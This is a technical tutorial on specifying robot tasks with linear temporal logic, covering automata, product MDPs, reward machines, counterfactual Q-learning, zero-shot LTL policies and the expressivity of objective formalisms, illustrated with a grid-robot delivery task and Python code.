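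An automaton does not keep information that doesn't affect the verdict. The state "violated" does not record whether the robot went to the lab too early or drove into the hot cell, which a user may want to know when working out what went wrong. To preserve such details, *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) keeps a separate status (true, false or open) for every subformula at every time step.

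### Running the grid and the automaton together

The transition table fits in a few lines of code, and joining it to the world model takes a few more:

```python
def delta(q, label):                     # the automaton
    if q == "violated" or "hot" in label: return "violated"
    if q == "waiting for sample":
        if "sample" in label: q = "waiting for lab"
        elif "lab" in label:  return "violated"
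    if q == "waiting for lab" and "lab" in label: return "delivered"
    return q

def step(s, q, a):                       # the product model
    t = T(s, a)
    return t, delta(q, L(t))
```

A state of the *product model* pairs a cell with an automaton state, so 100 cells and four automaton states give 400 pairs. The robot can reach 394 of them from the dock. The other six are contradictory, such as the robot standing in the hot cell while the automaton is still in the state "waiting for sample".

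Here are the robot's two plans, first the six "east" commands and then the 22-command tour that ends by repeating "west" at the dock:

```
six times "east"
  step  0   (0, 0)   {dock}     waiting for sample
  step  2   (2, 0)   {}         waiting for sample
  step  3   (3, 0)   {hot}      violated
  step  6   (6, 0)   {lab}      violated

the tour
  step  0   (0, 0)   {dock}     waiting for sample
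  step  6   (2, 4)   {sample}   waiting for lab
  step 14   (6, 0)   {lab}      delivered
  step 22   (0, 0)   {dock}     delivered, accepting
  step 23   (0, 0)   {dock}     delivered, accepting
  ...
```

The first run fails at step 3, and a planner can stop exploring it there because no transition leads out of "violated". The second is what Tumova and colleagues call a lasso, a finite path followed by a cycle that the robot repeats forever. If the product has an accepting run, it also has an accepting lasso. The product has finitely many pairs, so an accepting run must return to the same pair with an accepting transition in between, and the robot can repeat that stretch. A planner for infinite tasks can therefore use ordinary graph search to find a path to a cycle that contains an accepting transition.

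(Conventions differ slightly. In the product that Tumova and colleagues define, the automaton reads the label of the state that the robot is leaving, so it runs one step behind.)

A policy on the product can depend on the automaton state as well as the cell. At (1, 1), the robot should go north if it is waiting for the sample, east if it is waiting for the lab, and west if it has delivered. No policy that depends only on the cell can do all three.

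The product also works when the wheels slip. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) attaches labels to transitions. With labels on states, its definition becomes

$$P^{\times}\big((s,q),\,a,\,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

From each state, the automaton has only one transition for each label, so all the randomness comes from the robot. Each run of the MDP therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and a policy satisfies the formula with the same probability in both.

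### Adding a flag to the state instead

All this may look like a lot of machinery for remembering one visit. A programmer could simply add a "has visited the sample store" flag to the state and keep using a goal predicate:

```python
def T_flag(s, a):                        # s is (cell, visited)
    t = T(s[0], a)
    return t, s[1] or "sample" in L(t)

def goal_flag(s): return s[1] and "lab" in L(s[0])
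```

This objection is right for much of the specification, but the flag alone is not enough. A robot that starts at (7, 0) can drive through the lab on its way to the store, come back, and pass `goal_flag`. The programmer needs a second flag for "has broken a rule", and a third for "has delivered" if the robot is to do anything after that. Three flags have eight combinations, but only four are useful, partly because the other two flags no longer matter once the robot has broken a rule. Those four are the states of the automaton, so the programmer has built it by hand.

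Building it from the formula still has some advantages. The flags are easy to get wrong, as the first attempt shows. And `T` stays a model of the floor, whereas `T_flag` contains a fact about one particular errand, which will not appear in any recording of the robot's movements. (A programmer could of course keep the flags outside `T`, but then the result is a product model in all but name.)

The other advantage of an automaton is its size. Brindise and colleagues warn that writing past events into the state tends to make the number of states explode. An automaton also multiplies the state space, but it can be as small as any memory that classifies every trace correctly. Every finite-trace specification has a unique smallest deterministic automaton. If two histories lead to different states of that automaton, some continuation succeeds after one and fails after the other, since otherwise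 the two states could be merged. Any such memory must therefore also distinguish the two histories.

For tasks that end, the product brings back the kind of goal that the planner started with. Drop `G F dock` for a moment and let the run stop when the robot has delivered. The test is then

```python
def goal_product(s, q): return q == "delivered"
```

This is a goal predicate on pairs instead of cells. Breadth-first search over `step` returns a 14-command route that avoids the hot cell and goes through the store to the lab. Over finite traces, `G F dock` means "end at the dock". If the user puts it back and reads the whole formula over finite traces, the test becomes `q == "delivered" and "dock" in L(s)`, and the search returns a 22-command tour. The same method works for any LTLf formula. The objection that finite-trace goals need only a larger state, not a new kind of planner, is therefore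 correct.

Reaching a particular pair of model and automaton states can never guarantee `G F dock`, which requires the robot to dock again and again, because the robot may not dock again afterwards. A test that reads the robot's whole history has the same limitation. Acceptance depends on which transitions recur forever.

Even if the robot aims for a region of the product where success is always possible, its policy must keep bringing it back to the dock after it arrives. For MDPs, such a region is an *end component*, a set of pairs, each with some permitted actions, such that the permitted actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any pair in it to any other. With probability 1, the pairs and actions that a run repeats forever make up an end component. The 99 reachable "delivered" pairs, which include the dock, form one if the robot never takes an action that could lead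 into the hot cell. Reaching this component is an ordinary reachability problem, but a robot that parks in the far corner after the delivery stays inside it without returning to the dock. As *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes, an accepting end component can contain smaller ones that are not accepting.

### Büchi, Rabin and limit-deterministic automata

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) reads a finite trace and accepts if it stops in a final state. DFAs are enough for LTLf and for the infinite-trace formulas whose truth a finite prefix can guarantee, such as the order clauses.

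A *Büchi automaton* reads an infinite trace and accepts it if it passes an accepting mark infinitely often. The robot's automaton is deterministic. In a *nondeterministic* Büchi automaton, a state and a label may allow several next states, and the automaton accepts a trace if some sequence of choices passes an accepting mark infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, but some have no deterministic one.

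The standard example of a formula with no equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton is `F G dock`, which requires the robot to eventually stay at the dock forever. Suppose such an automaton existed. If it reads {dock} repeatedly, it must eventually pass an accepting mark, because a trace on which the robot stays docked forever satisfies the formula. If it then reads one empty label followed by {dock} repeatedly, it must pass an accepting mark again for the same reason. Repeating this gives a trace on which the robot leaves the dock infinitely often and the automaton passes infinitely many accepting marks, so the automaton accepts a trace that it should reject. The argument depends on determinism, which guarantees that the automaton's run on the start of a trace is the same whatever comes later.

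A nondeterministic automaton needs only two states. It can stay in "not settled yet" on any label and can switch to "settled" at any time. In "settled", it can continue only on labels that contain "dock". It accepts if it can stay in "settled" forever.

A *deterministic Rabin automaton* avoids the choice by using a richer acceptance condition. It has a list of pairs of state sets $(A_i, R_i)$ and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits $A_i$ infinitely often and $R_i$ only finitely often. For `F G dock`, the states "at the dock" and "away" are enough, with $A = \{\text{at the dock}\}$ and $R = \{\text{away}\}$. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula.

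A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* (LDBA) keeps the simple acceptance condition but restricts the choices. It has two deterministic parts, with all the accepting states in the second. The only choices are when to jump from the first part to the second and which state to jump to. The two-state automaton for `F G dock` has this form if the switch is a separate jump that reads no label.

### Why chance rules out free choices

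A nondeterministic automaton can work well on a deterministic model. If the planner controls every action, its plan determines the trace, so the planner can choose the automaton's transitions to fit that trace. In a stochastic model, the right transition may depend on outcomes that have not happened yet.

Suppose a conveyor belt takes the robot to the lab or to the sample store, each with probability 1/2. The requirement `X lab or X sample` then holds with probability 1. One correct automaton for this formula splits at the first step into a branch that requires `lab` in the next label and a branch that requires `sample`. At least one branch accepts any trace that satisfies the formula. But in the product, the agent has to choose a branch before the belt moves, so its maximum probability of success is 1/2 instead of 1.

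Schewe and Tang give a similar case, in which a random process emits zeros and ones and then only dollar signs forever. The requirement is that the last symbol before the dollar signs is a one. This holds with probability 1/4, but the best strategy in the product with their two-state automaton succeeds with probability only 1/8, because it must choose which one to treat as the last before the next symbol arrives.

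An automaton is *good for MDPs* if this never happens, so that the best probability in the product equals the true best satisfaction probability on every finite MDP. All deterministic automata have this property, as do the LDBAs produced by the standard translations from LTL, but some other LDBAs do not. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. For `F G dock`, the agent can wait to jump until the robot is at the dock and can stay there, without lowering the probability of satisfying the formula.

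LDBAs go back to work by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis on deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1. According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), researchers afterwards mostly preferred to determinise fully, into Rabin automata, because that also let them compute probabilities between 0 and 1. The preference has since shifted. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) describes good-for-MDPs automata as the state of the art for planning under uncertainty. Abate and colleagues choose LDBAs partly because Büchi marks convert easily to rewards (see the next section).

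### How large the automaton can get

In the worst case, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for a formula of length $n$ needs exponentially many states in $n$, and a deterministic automaton can need doubly exponentially many. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 5 gives $2^5 = 32$ states for the nondeterministic automaton and $2^{2^5} = 2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, for the deterministic one. The second exponential comes from determinisation, because a deterministic automaton has to keep track of all the choices that a nondeterministic one could have made.

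Making an automaton deterministic can require many more states. For example, take sequences of zeros and ones that end in a dollar sign, and require the $n$th symbol before the dollar sign to be a one. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which one is the right one and count $n$ steps from there, which takes $n + 2$ states. A deterministic automaton has to track the last $n$ symbols because the dollar sign could come next at any point, and that takes at least $2^n$ states. For $n = 10$, the nondeterministic automaton needs 12 states and the deterministic one needs at least 1,024.

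Good-for-MDPs automata can still be exponentially larger than ordinary nondeterministic ones. Schewe and Tang found requirements for which an ordinary nondeterministic automaton needs $n + 1$ states and any good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least $2^n$.

Some everyday tasks are expensive for every type of automaton so far described. Suppose the robot has to inspect $n$ places in any order:

```
F place1 and F place2 and ... and F placen
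```

The automaton has to record which places the robot has already visited, so it needs a state for each of the $2^n$ possible sets of $n$ places. That is four states for two places and 1,024 for ten. No two of these states can be merged. If one history includes the pump room and another does not, then visiting every other place finishes the task after the first history but not after the second.

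A nondeterministic automaton also needs at least 1,024 states. For each of the 1,024 sets of places, there is a history that visits exactly those places and a continuation that visits exactly the rest, and the automaton must accept the two together. With fewer states, the accepting runs for two different sets would be in the same state where the history ends. The automaton would then also accept each history followed by the other's continuation, even though at least one of these combinations misses a place.

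On the 100-cell grid, this task gives a product of 102,400 pairs, even though the grid and the robot's four moves are unchanged. A construction in *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (2023) uses even more memory because it also records which place the agent is currently working on. It needs $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ copies of smaller machines, or 5,120 for ten places. Visiting the places in a fixed order takes only $n + 1$ states, one for each number of places already visited.

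De Giacomo and colleagues say that the double exponential blow-up is rare in practice for LTLf. A program can also often avoid building the whole automaton by using progression to compute each state when a run first reaches it. Abate and colleagues tested this on a 7 by 7 grid of letters, with tasks that offered six alternative itineraries of four stops each and one letter to avoid throughout. The full automata had 1,072 states on average. Their agent built about seven states per run and completed 91% of the tasks, while an earlier system that builds the full automaton and enumerates its paths failed to choose a single action within ten minutes. Their agent could build so few states because it followed one run at a time. A planner that has to compare many possible runs may need much more of the automaton, and it also needs time to search the product.

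## Reward machines and how agents learn with them

An automaton accepts or rejects each run, which is enough for a planner that can search the product model, but many agents have no model to search. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that outputs these rewards. Like an automaton, it changes state as it reads propositions, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier in the run.

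Reward machines date from 2018. The definition used below comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), which starts from the observation that reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as a black box. Somebody has to program that function, so the agent might as well see the code and learn faster from it.

### What a reward machine consists of

A reward machine runs alongside an MDP with states $S$, actions $A$ and propositions $\mathcal{P}$. It is a tuple $(U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r)$:

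- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one in which the machine starts.
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. It is empty for tasks that never end.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ takes the current machine state and a label and returns the next machine state.
- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ takes the current machine state and returns a reward function.

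The last part, $\delta_r$, outputs a function. While the machine is in state $u$, the function $\delta_r(u)$ assigns a reward to each transition of the world. In a *simple* reward machine, $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ instead returns a number that depends only on the machine state and the label.

Simple reward machines are enough for most of the examples that Toro Icarte and colleagues give. They needed the full version for a simulated running robot that loses a little reward whenever it applies large forces to its joints, because those forces are part of the action and no proposition records them.

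The machine reads the label of a whole transition $(s, a, s')$, but on the grid it is enough to apply `L` to the cell the robot enters.

### The robot's task as a reward machine

The automaton from the previous section already has the right states. "Violated" becomes the only terminal state, and `delta` serves as $\delta_u$. What remains is to choose the rewards, for example 10 for the delivery and 1 for each later step that ends at the dock:

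```python
def reward(u, label):                    # u is the machine's state
    v = delta(u, label)
    if v != "delivered": return 0
    if u != "delivered": return 10       # the delivery itself
    return 1 if "dock" in label else 0   # at the dock afterwards
```

The 22-command tour, followed by "west" forever, then earns these rewards:

```
  step  6   (2, 4)   {sample}   waiting for lab     0
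  step 14   (6, 0)   {lab}      delivered          10
  step 22   (0, 0)   {dock}     delivered           1
  step 23   (0, 0)   {dock}     delivered           1
  ...                           (all other steps    0)
```

The drive straight along the bottom row earns nothing, because the episode ends in the hot cell at step 3.

Agents usually maximise the *discounted return*, which multiplies each reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step it is delayed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tour's discounted return is $10 \cdot 0.9^{13} + 0.9^{21} + 0.9^{22} + \dots$, or about 3.64.

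At step 23, the robot tries to move west, but the edge of the floor blocks it, so it stays at the dock and receives a reward of 1. The same action in the same cell at step 1 would have earned 0. The rewards are therefore not *Markovian*, meaning that they depend on more than the current cell, the action and the next cell.

Over pairs of cell and machine state, they are. "West" from the dock always earns 1 in the state "delivered" and 0 in the state "waiting for sample". In general, the reward in the product model is

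$$r'\big((s,u),\,a,\,(s',u')\big) = \delta_r(u)(s, a, s').$$

The product of the world and the reward machine is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of a world state and a machine state. Every policy on this MDP has the same expected return as in the original world with rewards from the machine. Any reinforcement learning algorithm for MDPs therefore works on the pairs without modification.

### Maximum reward and maximum probability of success

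The policy that earns the most discounted reward may not be the one most likely to meet the specification. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing and can choose between a 22-step route that always succeeds and a 14-step route that fails one time in ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted reward is $0.9^{21}$, about 0.11, for the safe route and $0.9 \cdot 0.9^{13}$, about 0.23, for the risky one, so the robot will learn to take the risky route.

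One remedy, called eventual discounting, gives a reward of 1 for each accepting mark of a Büchi automaton and discounts only from one mark to the next, regardless of the number of steps between them. The first mark is then worth 1 whenever it comes, so the safe route is worth 1 and the risky one 0.9. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) state in *DeepLTL* that, under this scheme, the policy with the highest return falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most $2\log(1/\gamma)\,O$, where $O$ is the largest average number of accepting marks that any policy collects on runs that fail. This bound is useful only if failing runs cannot collect many marks. The grid robot can dock any number of times before it drives into the hot cell, so $O$ has no upper limit and the bound guarantees nothing.

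Eventual discounting also gives an agent no reason to hurry, since a robot that takes a thousand steps to reach the lab earns as much reward as one that takes fourteen. Jackermeier and Abate therefore chose ordinary discounting for their own agents, accepting a possible loss in satisfaction probability. Abate and colleagues note that no such conversion into rewards exists for Rabin automata.

### Q-learning on the pairs

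Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. The entry for a state and an action is the return that the agent expects if it takes the action and acts as well as possible afterwards. With a reward machine, each entry has a cell, a machine state and an action. After a move from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ with reward $r$, the algorithm shifts the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate:

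$$Q(s,u,a) \;\leftarrow\; Q(s,u,a) + \alpha\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a)\Big)$$

This method finds an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair, but it makes poor use of experience. A robot that learns the way to the lab while waiting for the sample must learn it again in the state "waiting for lab", because the table has separate entries for the two states.

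### Counterfactual experiences

Toro Icarte and colleagues fixed this with a small change. The floor works the same way in every machine state, and the agent can compute what the machine would have done in each of them. So one real move can update the table for all machine states at once:

```python
STATES = ["waiting for sample", "waiting for lab", "delivered"]

def learn(s, a, t, states):              # the robot moved from s to t
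    for u in states:
        v, r = delta(u, L(t)), reward(u, L(t))
        future = 0 if v == "violated" else max(Q[t, v, b] for b in MOVES)
        Q[s, u, a] += alpha * (r + gamma * future - Q[s, u, a])
```

Plain Q-learning calls `learn` with only the machine's actual state in the list. The counterfactual method passes `STATES`.

Suppose that, early in training, the robot moves from (5, 0) into the lab without having visited the sample store. The episode ends with no reward, but the same move in the state "waiting for lab" would have counted as a delivery. With all entries at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the method uses this failed run to raise the entry for "east" at (5, 0) in that state from 0 to 5, so the robot learns how to finish the task.

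Only the machine state in these extra experiences is hypothetical. The move from $s$ to $s'$ was sampled from the environment's actual transition probabilities, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning still applies. The original 2018 method, QRM, kept a separate table or neural network for each machine state. With tables, the two methods make identical updates.

### A hierarchical version and its short sight

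The agent can also use the machine to break the task into pieces. For each pair of connected machine states, it learns a policy, called an *option*, for moving the machine from the first state to the second. A high-level policy then chooses among the options available in the current machine state. While training an option, the agent receives a bonus whenever the machine makes the intended transition, so it can learn the first part of the task even if it has never finished the whole task.

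Each option is optimized to cause its own transition as soon as possible, whatever comes next, which can make the whole task take longer. For example, a second sample store on the robot's floor at (5, 2) would be 7 moves from the dock and 3 from the lab, while the original is 6 from the dock and 8 from the lab. The best route uses the new store and takes 10 moves, but the option for "reach a sample store" goes to the original because it is closer to the dock, so the delivery takes 14. The high-level policy cannot correct this, because visits to either store cause the same machine transition and belong to the same option.

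### Extra rewards for progress

The robot's first reward comes after 14 correct moves, and an agent that explores at random may take a very long time to find it. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same if the extra reward has the form $\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state.

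Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from a simple reward machine, with no knowledge of the floor. They treat the machine as a small deterministic MDP in which the agent can pick the next label. They then compute the value of each machine state and use the negative of that value as the potential.

A shorter errand ends with the delivery and gives a reward of 1 for it. With the five labels that occur on the floor and $\gamma = 0.9$, the state "waiting for lab" has value 1, "waiting for sample" has value 0.9, and both endings have value 0. The potentials are the negatives of these values: −1, −0.9 and 0. An uneventful step earns an extra $0.9 \cdot (-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ before the visit to the store and 0.1 after it. These small rewards encourage the robot to move to the later stage.

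Driving into the hot cell from the first stage earns an extra 0.9 at once, but this does not change the best policy, because every course of events collects the same discounted total of extra reward. A robot that wanders forever without visiting the store also gets $0.09 + 0.081 + \dots = 0.9$. During learning, though, the agent sees the large immediate reward first.

### What the first experiments found

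Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with plain Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine states. In an office grid with four delivery and patrol tasks, the counterfactual method soon solved all four optimally. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but settled on longer routes. In a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, rewards were too rare for plain Q-learning to work.

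The clearest results come from the running robot, a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah". In one task, it had to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. The agent trained with counterfactual experiences completed 9 laps on average, and the one trained with the hierarchical method completed around 6. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the counterfactual agent learned to brake before the turn. The plain method was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took over three days.

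In a second task, the robot had to run past a chain of markers, with a large reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experiences helped only in some runs, because almost none of the robot's actual moves would have earned the large reward in any machine state.

Shaping helped plain and counterfactual learning on the grids, but it did not help any method in the continuous worlds. The other methods also used more computing time than the plain method. For ten tasks in a world of bouncing balls, training took 3.1 hours with the plain method, 23.4 hours with counterfactual experiences and 37.1 hours with the hierarchy.

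### Machines that a planner writes

A reward machine may impose an order of steps that the task doesn't require, and the agent then learns the best policy for the machine instead of the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* by generating the machine from a symbolic model of the world.

In Varricchione and colleagues' main example, an agent needs a bridge, which it can make from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed. Earlier methods used a planner to find one plan and turned that plan into a machine, which committed the agent to iron even if it was surrounded by grass. The new method computes every plan, leaves the order of steps open wherever it doesn't matter, and builds one machine that covers all the plans. Varricchione and colleagues proved that the best policy for this machine is at least as good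 as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan.

The agents trained for 10 million steps on maps of 41 by 41 cells. Those with permissive machines earned higher rewards in all three tasks but took longer to learn because they had more options to explore. On one map, where the task was to obtain gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine finished in 60 steps. An agent with a rope-bridge machine needed 63, and one with an iron-bridge machine still could not finish the task after training. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the symbolic model, so the method suits small, abstract models.

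### One policy for formulas it has never seen

All the agents described so far learn one task or a fixed set of tasks. If the user swaps the lab for the greenhouse, the agent must be trained again. Toro Icarte and colleagues left open how a policy could generalise to new reward machines. Later work made more progress with LTL, by training one neural network that also takes a description of the remaining task as input.

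The early system LTL2Action gave the network the formula itself and rewrote it by progression after each step. The agent received its reward when the formula became `true`, so it could not learn tasks like `G F dock`, for which that never happens. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL reads the automaton instead. It searches the automaton for paths to an accepting cycle and turns each path into a list of labels to reach and labels to avoid. For the robot, the list is

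```
reach {sample}, avoid {lab} and {hot}
reach {lab},    avoid {hot}
reach {dock},   avoid {hot}              (repeat)
```

DeepLTL trains without formulas. Each episode starts with a random list, which is very short early in training, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for completing it and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid. When a user supplies a new formula, the system builds the automaton, extracts the possible lists, and follows the one that looks most promising from the robot's position. If the task is to reach green or yellow and never touch blue, the system can choose yellow because blue lies close to the path to green.

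Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in LetterWorld, the letter grid from the previous section, and in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot with distance sensors drives among coloured zones. On five complex LetterWorld tasks, DeepLTL completed 97% to 100% of runs, LTL2Action completed 41% to 79%, and GCRL-LTL, which chains together policies for single propositions, completed 82% to 100%. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 90% to 98% of runs and needed 23% to 42% fewer steps than GCRL-LTL.

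Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argued that the long lists were a weakness, because a network trained on short lists does badly on longer ones. Their system, GenZ-LTL, shows the network only the current line of the list. It also replaces the robot's separate readings for every colour with the distances to the colour it should reach and to the nearest colour it should avoid. During training, it treats "avoid" as a hard constraint instead of a penalty to trade against speed. On endless tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL broke the "never" clause in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL.

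An agent that considers only one subgoal at a time is short-sighted in the same way as the hierarchical method. Abate and colleagues show this with two one-way conveyor belts that lead to separate rooms. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is to fetch a parcel and then a specified tool. An agent that sees only "reach a parcel" can't know which belt to take, so if the task is equally likely to specify either tool, it succeeds at most half the time. Their system, SemLTL, gives the network two kinds of information about each automaton state: how much each label would advance the remaining formula, and which propositions will matter afterwards. SemLTL learned the optimal policy when it had the second kind of information, but its success rate stayed at 50% without it.

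*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a version of ZoneEnv where all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that require foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49% to 65% of runs. The paper's system, StructLTL, keeps the whole list but writes each line as a short logical condition, such as "carrying the crate and in region B", so that the network can recombine conditions it has already learned. GenZ-LTL was still faster when it succeeded.

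| Tasks | DeepLTL | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, four longer tasks | 76% | GenZ-LTL, 95% |
| ZoneEnv, four longer tasks | 87% | GenZ-LTL, 98% |
| ZoneEnv with vanishing zones, three tasks | 78–89% | StructLTL, 92–94% |
| Warehouse, six tasks with new combinations of three conditions | 4–78% | StructLTL, 77–97% |
| ZoneEnv, automata with 1,162 states on average | no action within ten minutes | SemLTL, 79% |

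The gains are mostly on long, complex or unfamiliar tasks. On small tasks, SemLTL and DeepLTL both scored 98% in LetterWorld, and they scored 92% and 93% respectively in ZoneEnv. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a statistically significant difference between its method, LOTUS, and DeepLTL in only five of ten comparisons in those two worlds.

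Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Guo and colleagues measured success rates of 81% to 91% for DeepLTL on four LetterWorld tasks from the DeepLTL paper, which had reported 97% to 100%. Part of the gap may be because Guo and colleagues ran the policies without randomness.

*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplements six systems in one code base and tests them under the same conditions in four environments. Systems that consider the whole task performed worse as the number of propositions grew. Those that handled many propositions better did not consider the whole task, and they depended on simplifications specific to one environment, such as GenZ-LTL's merged sensor readings. The new code also trains ten copies of DeepLTL in 8.2 minutes, down from 14 hours.

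### Replacing real steps with simulated ones

Counterfactual experiences vary the machine state but still need a real move for each cell and action. A world model can supply the move as well. On the robot's floor, 294 reachable pairs of cell and machine state are free of violations. To try all four actions once in each of them, plain Q-learning needs at least 1,176 real moves. With counterfactual experiences, 396 are enough, four for each cell except the hot one. With a correct world model, the robot needs none:

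```python
for s in cells:
    for a in MOVES:
        learn(s, a, T(s, a), STATES)
```

Repeating this loop fills in the whole table before the robot has moved. (Toro Icarte and colleagues did not use a world model, but they expected that similar ideas would work with one.)

Agents with neural world models commonly learn from simulated steps. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early system, SimPLe, that alternated between collecting 6,400 real frames of an Atari game and training on imagined play. After 100,000 real steps, it did 2.1 times as well as a strong system without a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent improves its policy entirely on imagined runs.

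Training a policy in a neural world model requires a way to decide whether an imagined state deserves a reward. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on robot policies, uses a separate neural network to classify whether the task looks complete in each imagined state. The researchers did not train such a network for a second world model, because that model was not accurate enough to use for improving a policy. Assigning rewards is easier with a symbolic world model, because its predicted states have named variables and the labelling function and reward machine can run on them directly, as they do in `learn` above.

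The agent also learns the model's mistakes. In the earlier example, a programmer changed `T` so that the robot cannot enter the hot cell. In that model, "east" at (2, 0) leaves the robot where it is, so the label {hot} never occurs and the command's value in the table reflects only one wasted step. On the real floor, the same command moves the robot into the hot cell and ends the task.

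## What each language can and cannot express

The formula, automaton and reward machine for the robot's errand do not always favour the same behaviour. Discounting, for example, favoured the risky 14-step route over the safe 22-step one. Some preferences can be expressed in one language but not in another.

### Comparing languages by how they rank policies

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. In each of them, an objective ranks all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. An LTL formula ranks policies by satisfaction probability, and a reward machine ranks them by expected discounted return. A third option is the *limit average*, the reward per step in the long run:

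$$J(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Subramani and colleagues determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of languages. They compared whole rankings rather than only the best policies because training often ends before the agent finds the best policy. An objective that also ranks mediocre policies correctly gives the agent a better signal during training.

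LTL, reward machines and limit averages each turn out to express rankings that the other two cannot. Three small examples show where the differences come from:

| What the user prefers | Discounted reward | Average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of the hot cell; every constant risk per step is equally bad | no | yes | yes |
| Parking at the dock over the store, and the store over the lab | yes | yes | no |
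| Passing the store on the way home to the dock | yes | no | yes |

In the hot-cell example, suppose the robot stands at (2, 0) and has two commands. "South" has no effect because the robot is at the edge, and "east" takes it into the hot cell, where the heat permanently disables it. A policy chooses "east" with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. If $\varepsilon = 0$, `G not hot` holds with probability 1. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, the robot eventually enters the hot cell with probability 1, so `G not hot` holds with probability 0.

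A discounted return cannot jump like this, because rewards far in the future hardly count and a small change to the policy has only a small effect on earlier rewards. If entering the hot cell gives a reward of −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return is $-\varepsilon / (1 - 0.9(1-\varepsilon))$, which is about −0.0099 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and rises smoothly to 0 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. To match the formula, the return would have to be the same for every positive $\varepsilon$ and higher at 0, which is impossible for a continuous function. A reward machine has the same limit, because its return is also a discounted sum.

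This jump may not be what the user wants. `G not hot` gives a score of 0 both to a robot that stays out of the hot cell for a thousand steps on average and to one that enters it immediately. Adding a time limit distinguishes them, because the first robot satisfies "not in the hot cell during the first 100 steps" with probability $0.999^{100}$, about 0.90, and the second with probability 0.

LTL cannot express the parking example because a formula is either true or false of a run. In a deterministic environment, a formula can therefore sort the deterministic policies into at most two ranks. The example needs three ranks, which rewards can produce by giving 3, 2 and 1 for each step at the dock, the store and the lab respectively.

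Events that happen only finitely often do not affect the long-run average reward. Two robots that drive home from the lab and park at the dock have the same average, even if only one of them passed the store.

Some reasonable preferences cannot be expressed in any of these languages. For example, a user may want the robot to reach the lab with probability at least 0.9 and not care about any improvement beyond that. LTL, reward machines and limit averages all take an average over runs, so when the only outcomes are success and failure, a higher probability of success always scores higher. One formalism in the comparison can express such a threshold because it applies a function after taking the average. The most general formalisms can express everything mentioned so far, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is tractable to optimise in general.

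The comparison covers only *stationary* policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. This excludes the 22-command tour that ends with "west" forever, because that policy leaves the dock at the start but stays there later. Subramani and colleagues chose stationary policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them, and they report that many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies that depend on the history.

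### Tasks that no memoryless reward captures

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward, which is a reward machine with one state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can capture. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures it if exactly those policies are optimal. No Markovian reward captures the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are "always north", "always south", "always east" and "always west".

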